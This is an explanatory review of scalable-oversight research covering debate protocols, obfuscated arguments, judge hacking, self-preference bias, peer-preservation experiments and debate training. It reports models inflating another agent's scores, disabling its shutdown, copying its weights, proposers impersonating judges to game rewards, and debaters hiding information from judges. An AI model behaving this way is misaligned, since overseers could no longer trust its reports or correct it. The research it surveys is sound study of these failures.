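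Their one experiment illustrates why debaters must commit to a claim. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. The liar in this game could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them.

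### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic in the disputed sum has to know which half is false at each split. If it knew only that the total was wrong, it would have to guess each time, and with 1,048,576 customers it would find a single false record in about one debate in a million. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often put an honest opponent in this position, which they call the *obfuscated arguments* problem. The dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. Both sides know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

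Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X* either, so it must be prime. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. To say which one, it would need to know roughly how large the factors are, and if it could keep answering such questions, it could factor the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but it can't tell which. A judge who samples steps will find that every step sampled from the honest proof is right, but so is almost every step sampled from the dishonest argument.

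Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. Their stronger evidence comes from debates between people about physics, where they believed they could construct such arguments for every question they had studied. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, but the debater doesn't need to know which are false.

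This means a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full or robust, meaning that a false conclusion would require many flawed steps. If at least 10% of the steps in any false argument were flawed, 50 random checks would miss every flaw 0.5% of the time. If only one step in a thousand were flawed, the same number of checks would miss every flaw 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have only polynomial computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the questions for which someone can write out a whole proof and a fast, randomised checker can verify it. MA falls well short of PSPACE, the class that debate was originally hoped to cover.

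The restriction matters because much expert knowledge doesn't come with such a proof. An experienced engineer might be 90% sure that a script will corrupt data because it resembles scripts that did. A step-by-step explanation that a layperson could verify might take far longer to write than the script, and if it contained an error, the engineer might not be able to find it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

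*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. The honest debater in the original framework might need to simulate a system for an exponential number of steps, but in these protocols it needs only a polynomial number, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem. Suppose each of 20 steps in a simulation has a 50% chance of favoring the proposer. A proposer that chose the outcomes could make all 20 favor it. No single step would look suspicious, although the chance of getting all 20 at random is about one in a million.

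Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for random systems in detail. The proposer claims that a certain procedure, which may consult human judgement along the way, would answer "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. The debate then works through the procedure:

1. The proposer states the probability of the next result.
2. Each side contributes to a random draw that decides the result, so neither can choose it alone.
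3. The critic can stop the debate at any step where it thinks the stated probability is wrong.
4. If it does, the judge samples that one step many times and compares the average with the proposer's figure. If the critic never stops the debate, the final result stands.

When the proposer's claim is true, an honest proposer wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever the critic does. The guarantee assumes that the procedure is not too sensitive to small errors. Roughly, if the probability of every human judgement along the way shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most a constant *K* times as much. The number of samples the judge needs depends on *K*, not on the length of the procedure. But even at *K* = 1 the formula requires millions of samples, so the result describes how the work grows rather than a procedure for a human overseer to follow.

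Doubly-efficient debate requires the honest debater to be able to carry out the whole procedure. The judge does not have to read a long argument, but the debaters still need one that they can write out in full. The method therefore does not help an engineer whose doubts come from experience rather than from such an argument.

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters also have some freedom in what else they convey. The judge tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, and Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this tolerance to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing who wins. Similarly, a debater might honestly show that a database change is safe, but choose true examples that make the overseer favour a particular supplier. Holland and colleagues suggest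 looking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

*Prover–estimator debate*, a 2025 follow-up to doubly-efficient debate, addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, without having to say which one is false. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

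Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither side knows which one. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. The prover can gain only by finding an estimate that is wrong in a direction it can predict, and it can't do that without knowing where the flaw is. An obfuscated argument therefore no longer gives the prover an advantage.

This protection makes some true claims harder to establish. The protocol requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't become much more or less probable when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An argument that depends on 1,000 independent subclaims all being true is not stable. If the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%, and the prover may be unable to show that any single estimate is too low. Barnes and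 Christiano had a similar difficulty in their experiments, where judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. So the protocol can defend an overseer against long false arguments, but an honest adviser has to find a stable argument for each true claim, and one may not always exist.

### A human questioning one AI

Most overseers consult one AI, with no second AI to argue against it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this case with a model from cryptography and complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In each round, the human chooses something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the human carries out the check. The human rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

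The guarantee against false claims depends on two rates. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the human performs correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the human does perform it correctly. A false claim fails at least when the human makes no mistake and the check exposes the problem, so its chance of passing one round is at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

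A running total starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. If the human accepts only when the total reaches 1/*δ*, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, however the AI adapts its answers. For *δ* = 5%, the total must reach 20.

Each additional check also gives the human another chance to reject a true claim. The AI may answer a fair question poorly, so a third rate, *a*, is the lowest probability that its answer is adequate. After *n* rounds, the human accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

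Zhang and colleagues illustrate these formulas with the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The human can check the product with a quick random test instead of repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so *q* = 0.5. Suppose the human performs the test correctly at least 99.15% of the time and the AI responds adequately at least 99% of the time. Then *q̄* = 1 − 0.9915 × 0.5, or about 0.504. The total is only about 15 after four passed tests but reaches 31 after five. With five tests, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 0.504⁵, or 3.3%, and the chance of accepting a correct one is at least (0.99 × 0.9915)⁵, or 91%.

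The table compares this with one long check of the whole product and with the earlier database example, in which a flawed script gets ten of 10,000 merges wrong and the overseer checks pairs at random. The last row assumes the overseer checks 99% of pairs correctly and the AI always answers adequately.

| Check | *q* | *c* | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
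|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test of the product | 50% | 99.15% | 5 | 3.3% | 91% |
| Repeating the whole multiplication | 0% | 93.8% | 1 | 6.2% | 94% |
| Random pair of merged records | 99.9% | 99% | 3,025 | 5.0% | About 0% |

The five short tests meet the 5% target and the single long check doesn't, although the long check would be perfect if the human made no mistakes. This result depends on how hard each task is for people, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. When they halved the assumed mental load of the long check, it met the target too.

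Small checks don't help with the database because each one is such weak evidence that the overseer needs thousands. Over that many checks, the overseer will probably misread a correct pair and reject a sound script. Rechecking every apparent mismatch could reduce such errors, but the overseer would still have thousands of pairs to check. Splitting an argument into steps is useful only if a false claim has a good chance of failing at each step.

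The AI must not be able to influence which checks count. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser lists every requirement of the schedule before the conversation starts and picks which ones to check at random. The organiser can still follow up on suspicious answers if a fixed share of the checks remains random. But if only half of the checks are random and the others catch nothing, each round is about half as likely to expose a false claim.

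The rate *c* is harder to guarantee, because it must hold no matter what the AI says. An overseer who misreads 1% of ordinary records might misread many more when a persuasive adviser explains them. The formal models of debate mostly avoid this problem by defining the correct answer as whatever humans judge it to be. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes, but they still need a reliable upper limit on how often people make them.

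### Judges who make systematic errors

A low average error rate is not enough to protect a debate, because the debaters influence which question the judge finally answers. Suppose the overseer checking the disputed sum always misreads balances in one unusual format, which 1% of the records use. They would be wrong on 1% of randomly chosen records, but a dishonest proposer that knew this could put its false entry in a record in that format in every debate, and the overseer would confirm it each time.

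Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors of this kind could let a dishonest debater win. They call exploiting such errors *judge hacking*. People have habits a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

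Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sketched a protocol that tolerates some systematic errors by the human judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim, and its opponent may alter some of the judge's answers. A defence that depends on a few particular answers would then fail, even if the judge had got them right. A commenter asked how anyone would choose *ε*. If it is too low, the judge will make more errors than the protocol tolerates, and if it is too high, the debater will be able to defend few true claims against the opponent's changes.

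Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries of diverse judges could reduce judge hacking, but warn that majority voting doesn't remove a bias the judges share. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. If all seven make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and a debater that can fool one judge can fool the others.

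AI jurors share many of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between jurors' errors in juries drawn from a single model family, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Mixing families did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. These juries were not facing debaters trained to fool them, so their shared errors could do more harm in a real debate.

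### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines one in which training through debate helps make an AI honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that this argument depends on debate supplying a reward developers can trust, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Debate theory does not prove that any of these conditions holds for real models and human judges.

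The trusted reward depends on the judge. If a dishonest debater can find the questions the judge gets wrong, training will reward it for finding them.

Convergence means that training brings the debaters close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail. Two debaters might both become honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer see any. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always.

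Exploration means that the model tries enough different behaviours during training for its faults to be corrected. If a model never tries a certain argument in training, it never learns that the argument loses, and a model that deliberately avoided such arguments could keep a bad habit. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one debater fixed while training the other to find flaws in the fixed debater's answers that a human judge might miss. This would help expose hidden weaknesses, but only if the debater in training looks for them itself.

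The assumption about obfuscated arguments is the hardest to test on the proposals that matter most. Prover–estimator debate offers a way to satisfy it when true claims have stable arguments. Researchers can look for such arguments in mathematics or code, where they can check the answers by other means. If the search failed for a company-wide migration that no one has tried before, the overseer could not tell whether the migration was unsafe or the adviser had just found no stable argument for it.

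## What AI models say when their interests differ from the listener's

In theory, an adviser with a known bias reports only a rough range. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight AI models such a bias and had them play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models mostly reported an exact number with the bias added.

### A numerical game with a stated bias

Each prompt gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1), the model's bias and both players' payoffs. The model had to write one short message to a receiver, who would then choose an action. The researchers used five levels of bias and the same 200 states at each level. They wrote a neutral version of the prompt, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. They later added two versions with hints about the theoretical solution.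 Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In total, the researchers requested 39,569 messages.

The researchers scored how much the messages revealed about the state, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (enough to identify it fully). The averages below come from the first three prompts and exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which did not follow the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

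| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. With no bias, every model reported the exact state. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. Prompting for honesty or for the highest payoff made almost no difference. People who play this game in laboratories also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

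These results are only weak evidence that the models are honest, because their reports were false whenever there was a bias. An overseer who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration would gain the adviser nothing. But an overseer who believed the report would choose exactly the action the adviser wanted, so the models' usual message is the best lie to tell a credulous listener. The models also never faced a listener who corrected for the bias, because the researchers worked out the listener's actions afterwards from the messages.

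The reasoning models could produce the theoretical solution when a hint told them how many intervals it had. Given this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The other four models almost never did. It is less clear whether the reasoning models worked the intervals out. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true ones at all often, in 9–35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". The formula for the intervals is also standard enough that the models probably saw it in training.

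The researchers' planned analysis initially hid this ability. It took the first number in each message and used a single formula to convert it into an estimate of the state. That worked for plain numbers, but the hint led models to send a mix of interval labels and ranges, so the program treated the 7 in "Interval 7" and the 0.51 in "[0.51, 0.74]" as points on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval solution in 80% of its messages, yet the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54. They also corrected a second error, a penalty on extra intervals so large that the program could never find more than two. They then searched the messages directly for correct intervals, without a decoder, which confirmed the difference between the reasoning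 models and the others.

The models also had no good reason to be vague in this game. The receiver had already learned how to read each model's messages, so a sender lost less by revealing the state than by reporting a range. Following the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what models would do when being vague would benefit them.

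A model given a payoff in its prompt may also behave differently from one that acquired an interest through training. The models in the game received the size of their bias as a number and could simply add it. An adviser whose training rewarded approvals might have no such number, and its bias could appear in which facts it mentions, so the overseer could not correct for it by subtraction.

### Persuasion and cheap talk between models

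Training can directly give a model an interest in persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model try to change another's opinion on controversial claims taken from earlier studies and online debates. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward that rose as the listener's final position moved towards the claim, whether or not the claim was true. After training, the small model persuaded about as well as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to listeners it had not trained against.

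An adviser rewarded for approvals would face a similar incentive. But the listener in the main tests was itself a small AI model, and many of the claims were matters of opinion. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers generally found the listener's changes of mind reasonable. This supports using the model as a stand-in for a person, but it doesn't show that people would have changed their minds as much.

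AI models also respond to non-binding messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four repeated games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them, and they earned higher payoffs on average with messages. Much of the effect came from two models that switched actions almost every round when they could not communicate. The models could state their intentions but had no hidden facts to report, so the experiment shows that non-binding messages affect how models play, but not whether models would tell the truth about a proposal.

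### Recommendations that depend on the user's wealth

An adviser can also slant its recommendations without being given a reason to. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 models as personal agents in about 325,000 runs. The agents recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. The 32 invented users made identical requests but differed in their finances, work, health, neighbourhood and recent life events. The agents could learn these details from a profile or the user's emails.

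Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. When the researchers blocked access to financial information in the profile, the gaps for flights almost disappeared. Blocking other information, such as employment, usually left the gaps in place and sometimes widened them.

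A more expensive recommendation isn't always bad advice, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat. But some of the price gap between wealthy and poorer users remained even when they asked for the cheapest flight. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides cost. Setting a numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

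No seller paid these agents, and their instructions didn't favour expensive options. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. The users were synthetic and each made only one request, so the size of the gap in real use is unknown. Still, an overseer who looked only for conflicts of interest would have missed this slant. It also can't be corrected by subtracting a known amount, unlike the exaggeration in the numerical game. A user could detect it by looking at the cheapest flight on the list.

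### Rating their own work

An AI adviser might favour another AI's proposal in order to help the proposer, or because the two share a blind spot. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the proposal fixed and changing what the adviser knows about the proposer or about what will happen to it. The adviser's verdict should change with this information if it is trying to help the proposer, but not if the cause is a shared blind spot.

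*Self-preference*, the tendency of models to rate their own answers too highly, is easy to confuse with weak judgement. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge answers to it, including its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing models with others of similar ability. The measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76% on a set of maths problems, but it remained statistically significant for seven of the 11 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the apparent favouritism on the maths problems was therefore due to weak judgement, but some self-preference appears to be real.

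*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined other explanations for self-preference when models grade answers against a list of criteria. Models might favour text they find predictable, as their own usually is. But on coding tasks, self-preference remained among similarly predictable answers. It was stronger when the model identified the answer as its own. This fits a model preferring its own work, although the answers it recognises may also be the ones that best reflect its usual mistakes.

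Where the work appears in a conversation can matter more than who is named as its author. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. In one condition, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In others, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in a follow-up to that response.

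The models were more lenient towards actions in their own earlier output. In the coding test, a model rating patches in a new conversation ranked a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in a follow-up, and to 89% when it did so in the same response as the patch. In another test, the models wrote insecure code after following instructions planted in the files, and they were five times as likely to approve it in one of these two self-rating settings. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

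In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Ratings usually moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Loyalty would be a poor explanation for a model's leniency towards its own code in the original conversation, since a loyal model should respond to being told that the code is its own. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the leniency either, because the same model could often see the problem in a new conversation.

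Khullar and colleagues conclude that behaviour resembling collusion can arise in models that are not scheming, so it is not decisive evidence of a scheme. For the database change, the overseer should give the script to the adviser in a new conversation, even if the adviser and the proposer are the same model. Tests of the adviser should include scripts it wrote itself, because in the coding test the bias largely disappeared when models rated another model's code.

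### Protecting another model

Some experiments provide better evidence of a motive, because the adviser's behaviour changes with the consequences for another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company and gave it a task that, if done faithfully, would get another AI agent shut down. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes one scenario in which the model scored 20 of the other agent's answers. The answers were bad enough to put the agent below the score it needed to stay in use. The model learned from company files how well the two had worked together, but it was not instructed to protect the other agent.

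All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. Some inflated its scores, changed a setting to disable its shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous to an overseer than a false score, because it doesn't mislead them about the agent's work.

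The replication tested five of the models and, in most scenarios, also found that they protected an agent more often when they had a good working relationship with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

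In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and then gave a justification, which suggests that it did not simply overlook the conflict. But the motive may have little to do with loyalty to AI. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, four models protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI. The original researchers list role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm among the possible causes.

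In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models decide whether to shut down another agent. Some overrode their instructions, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully, so an overseer can't assume that every adviser will protect a proposer. The scenarios made the consequences for the other agent unusually clear. An adviser reviewing a database script would normally have no reason to think that rejecting it would shut down the proposer, and the overseer can keep any such information out of the adviser's prompt.

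Telling an AI judge about the consequences of its verdicts can change them, even when a motive to protect the judged model doesn't explain the change. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three open models judged whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. Some prompts warned that low scores would cause the judged model to be retrained or permanently shut down. With these warnings, the share of responses judged unsafe on two safety benchmarks fell by an average of about three percentage points.

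A third prompt said that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. The researchers expected this to make the judges stricter, but they became more lenient by about the same amount. This prompt also produced the largest drop, in which one judge went from calling 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers unsafe to calling 23.3% unsafe. The judges were lenient whether the prompt threatened the model or offered it a reward, so a wish to protect it is not the most natural explanation. The effect was also inconsistent, and one judge became slightly stricter on some subtly harmful answers. The researchers could read only one judge's reasoning, and a keyword search of it found no mention of the consequences, so an overseer might not find the cause of the leniency by reading a judge's reasoning. Gupta and colleagues suggest blind evaluation, in which the judge isn't told what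 its verdict will lead to.

### Sharing the same errors

Hiding the proposer's identity doesn't help if the adviser makes the same mistakes as the proposer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models and found substantial agreement. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although they had no publicly known relationship. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a better adviser's mistakes may be more like the proposer's.

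A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal an error it shares with another model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually gave it again when asked repeatedly. The sample was small, and the evidence that the models shared more errors than chance would produce was inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between different companies' models as proof that an answer is correct.

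AI judges can also share a tendency to err in a proposer's favor, which can look like covering for it. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers and found that the most common error in every model family was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on screenshots of what it had done, so they often missed failures that ended with a claim of success. This reliance can explain the errors even if the judges had no wish to protect the agent. An overseer could give the adviser only the script and the records for the database change, without the proposer's account of it.

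Consulting more models helps only to the extent that they miss different flaws. The critic described earlier, which finds 80% of flaws and can't fake any, is worth 0.52 per database change. A second critic of the same quality raises this to 0.66 if its misses are independent of the first critic's. If it misses nine in ten of the flaws the first one misses, the value rises only to 0.54.

The way the overseer combines the models' answers matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give. If the overseer can check the flaws that models report, such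 as two customer records that the script would wrongly merge, only one model needs to find each flaw.

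## Training experiments with AI critics and AI judges

Developers can train an AI critic to find flaws that other models miss, instead of asking more models for an opinion. But training rewards the critic when a judge accepts its criticism, so the critic may learn to find real flaws or to make invented ones convincing. Most experiments on this question use an AI model as the judge.

### Why an AI model stands in for the overseer

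Training requires far more verdicts than people can give. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, collected eight verdicts on every solution a model attempted. They chose a judge weaker than the model in training, to imitate an overseer who understands less than the adviser. AI development may also proceed this way, with each generation of models judging the next. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong. But overseers most need help with tasks that have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter article with the same title, give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is easy to maintain as well as able to pass tests.

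An AI judge can make a critic look less useful than it would be to a person. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged answers more accurately when they could read critiques and critiques of those critiques, but AI evaluators had notable difficulty with this kind of task.

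Using an AI judge in place of a human can also make a critic look more useful than it is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes an AI judge that believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Almost any critic would help a judge that gullible. A second AI judge might have the same weakness.

A *frozen* judge, one that training never updates, can't learn from its mistakes. The same trick can fool it every time, while a person who saw that trick in a hundred solutions would probably notice it. But a frozen judge doesn't get tired as a person does. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training data, so people overseeing a much more capable AI might fail in different ways.

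### Training an adviser to be checkable

An early line of work trained an adviser and a judge together, without a critic. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the adviser, called the prover, is rewarded when the judge, called the verifier, answers "yes", whatever the truth. The verifier is rewarded when its answer is right. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there and accept only if it found the sign. If there was no sign, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch of the image, and the verifier rejected it.

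The order of play matters in this game. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier must commit to a checking rule before it sees the case and before the prover chooses its messages, every equilibrium has a reliable rule, under which the prover can prove every true "yes" and no false one. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best to reveal nothing. If both commit at once, the verifier may end up ignoring the prover, as in the babbling outcome of cheap talk. This gives an overseer a reason to decide, before reading the adviser's case, what evidence would justify approval.

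*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models solving school mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model played two provers, a "helpful" one rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" one rewarded for incorrect solutions that it accepted. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to get incorrect solutions accepted.

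The experiment also gives some support to using a small model in place of a person. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the second result came from a pilot study that may have been flawed. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, and a verifier with as much training compute as the prover did not become harder to fool.

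The helpful prover, trained to write solutions that are easier to check, solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by training a solver to find the right answer and a separate translator to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. With small, older models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain the difference. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

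Both versions of the game need correct answers during training. When nobody can score a proposal, developers have only the judge's verdict to train on, and they need a way to stop the model from learning to fool the judge.

### Training a proposer and a critic against each other

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. Facing an opponent seemed to discourage the models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, even though direct refutation did not seem to influence the judge's decisions.

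Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. Each round of their main experiment had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
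4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, the researchers also trained one proposer without a critic and another on the true answers.

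The proposer's accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy was only about two percentage points, but the difference grew as training continued. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the proposer stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

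Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic.

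Part of the benefit may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems, so the proposer had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the critic's. It also rests on few runs: four with a critic, three without, and one that used the true answers.

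Two other ways of protecting the judge did not work. Showing it two solutions to compare made it easier to fool. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps lowered the proposer's accuracy, which then fell faster during training than it did in ordinary training without a critic.

### Critics that exploit the judge

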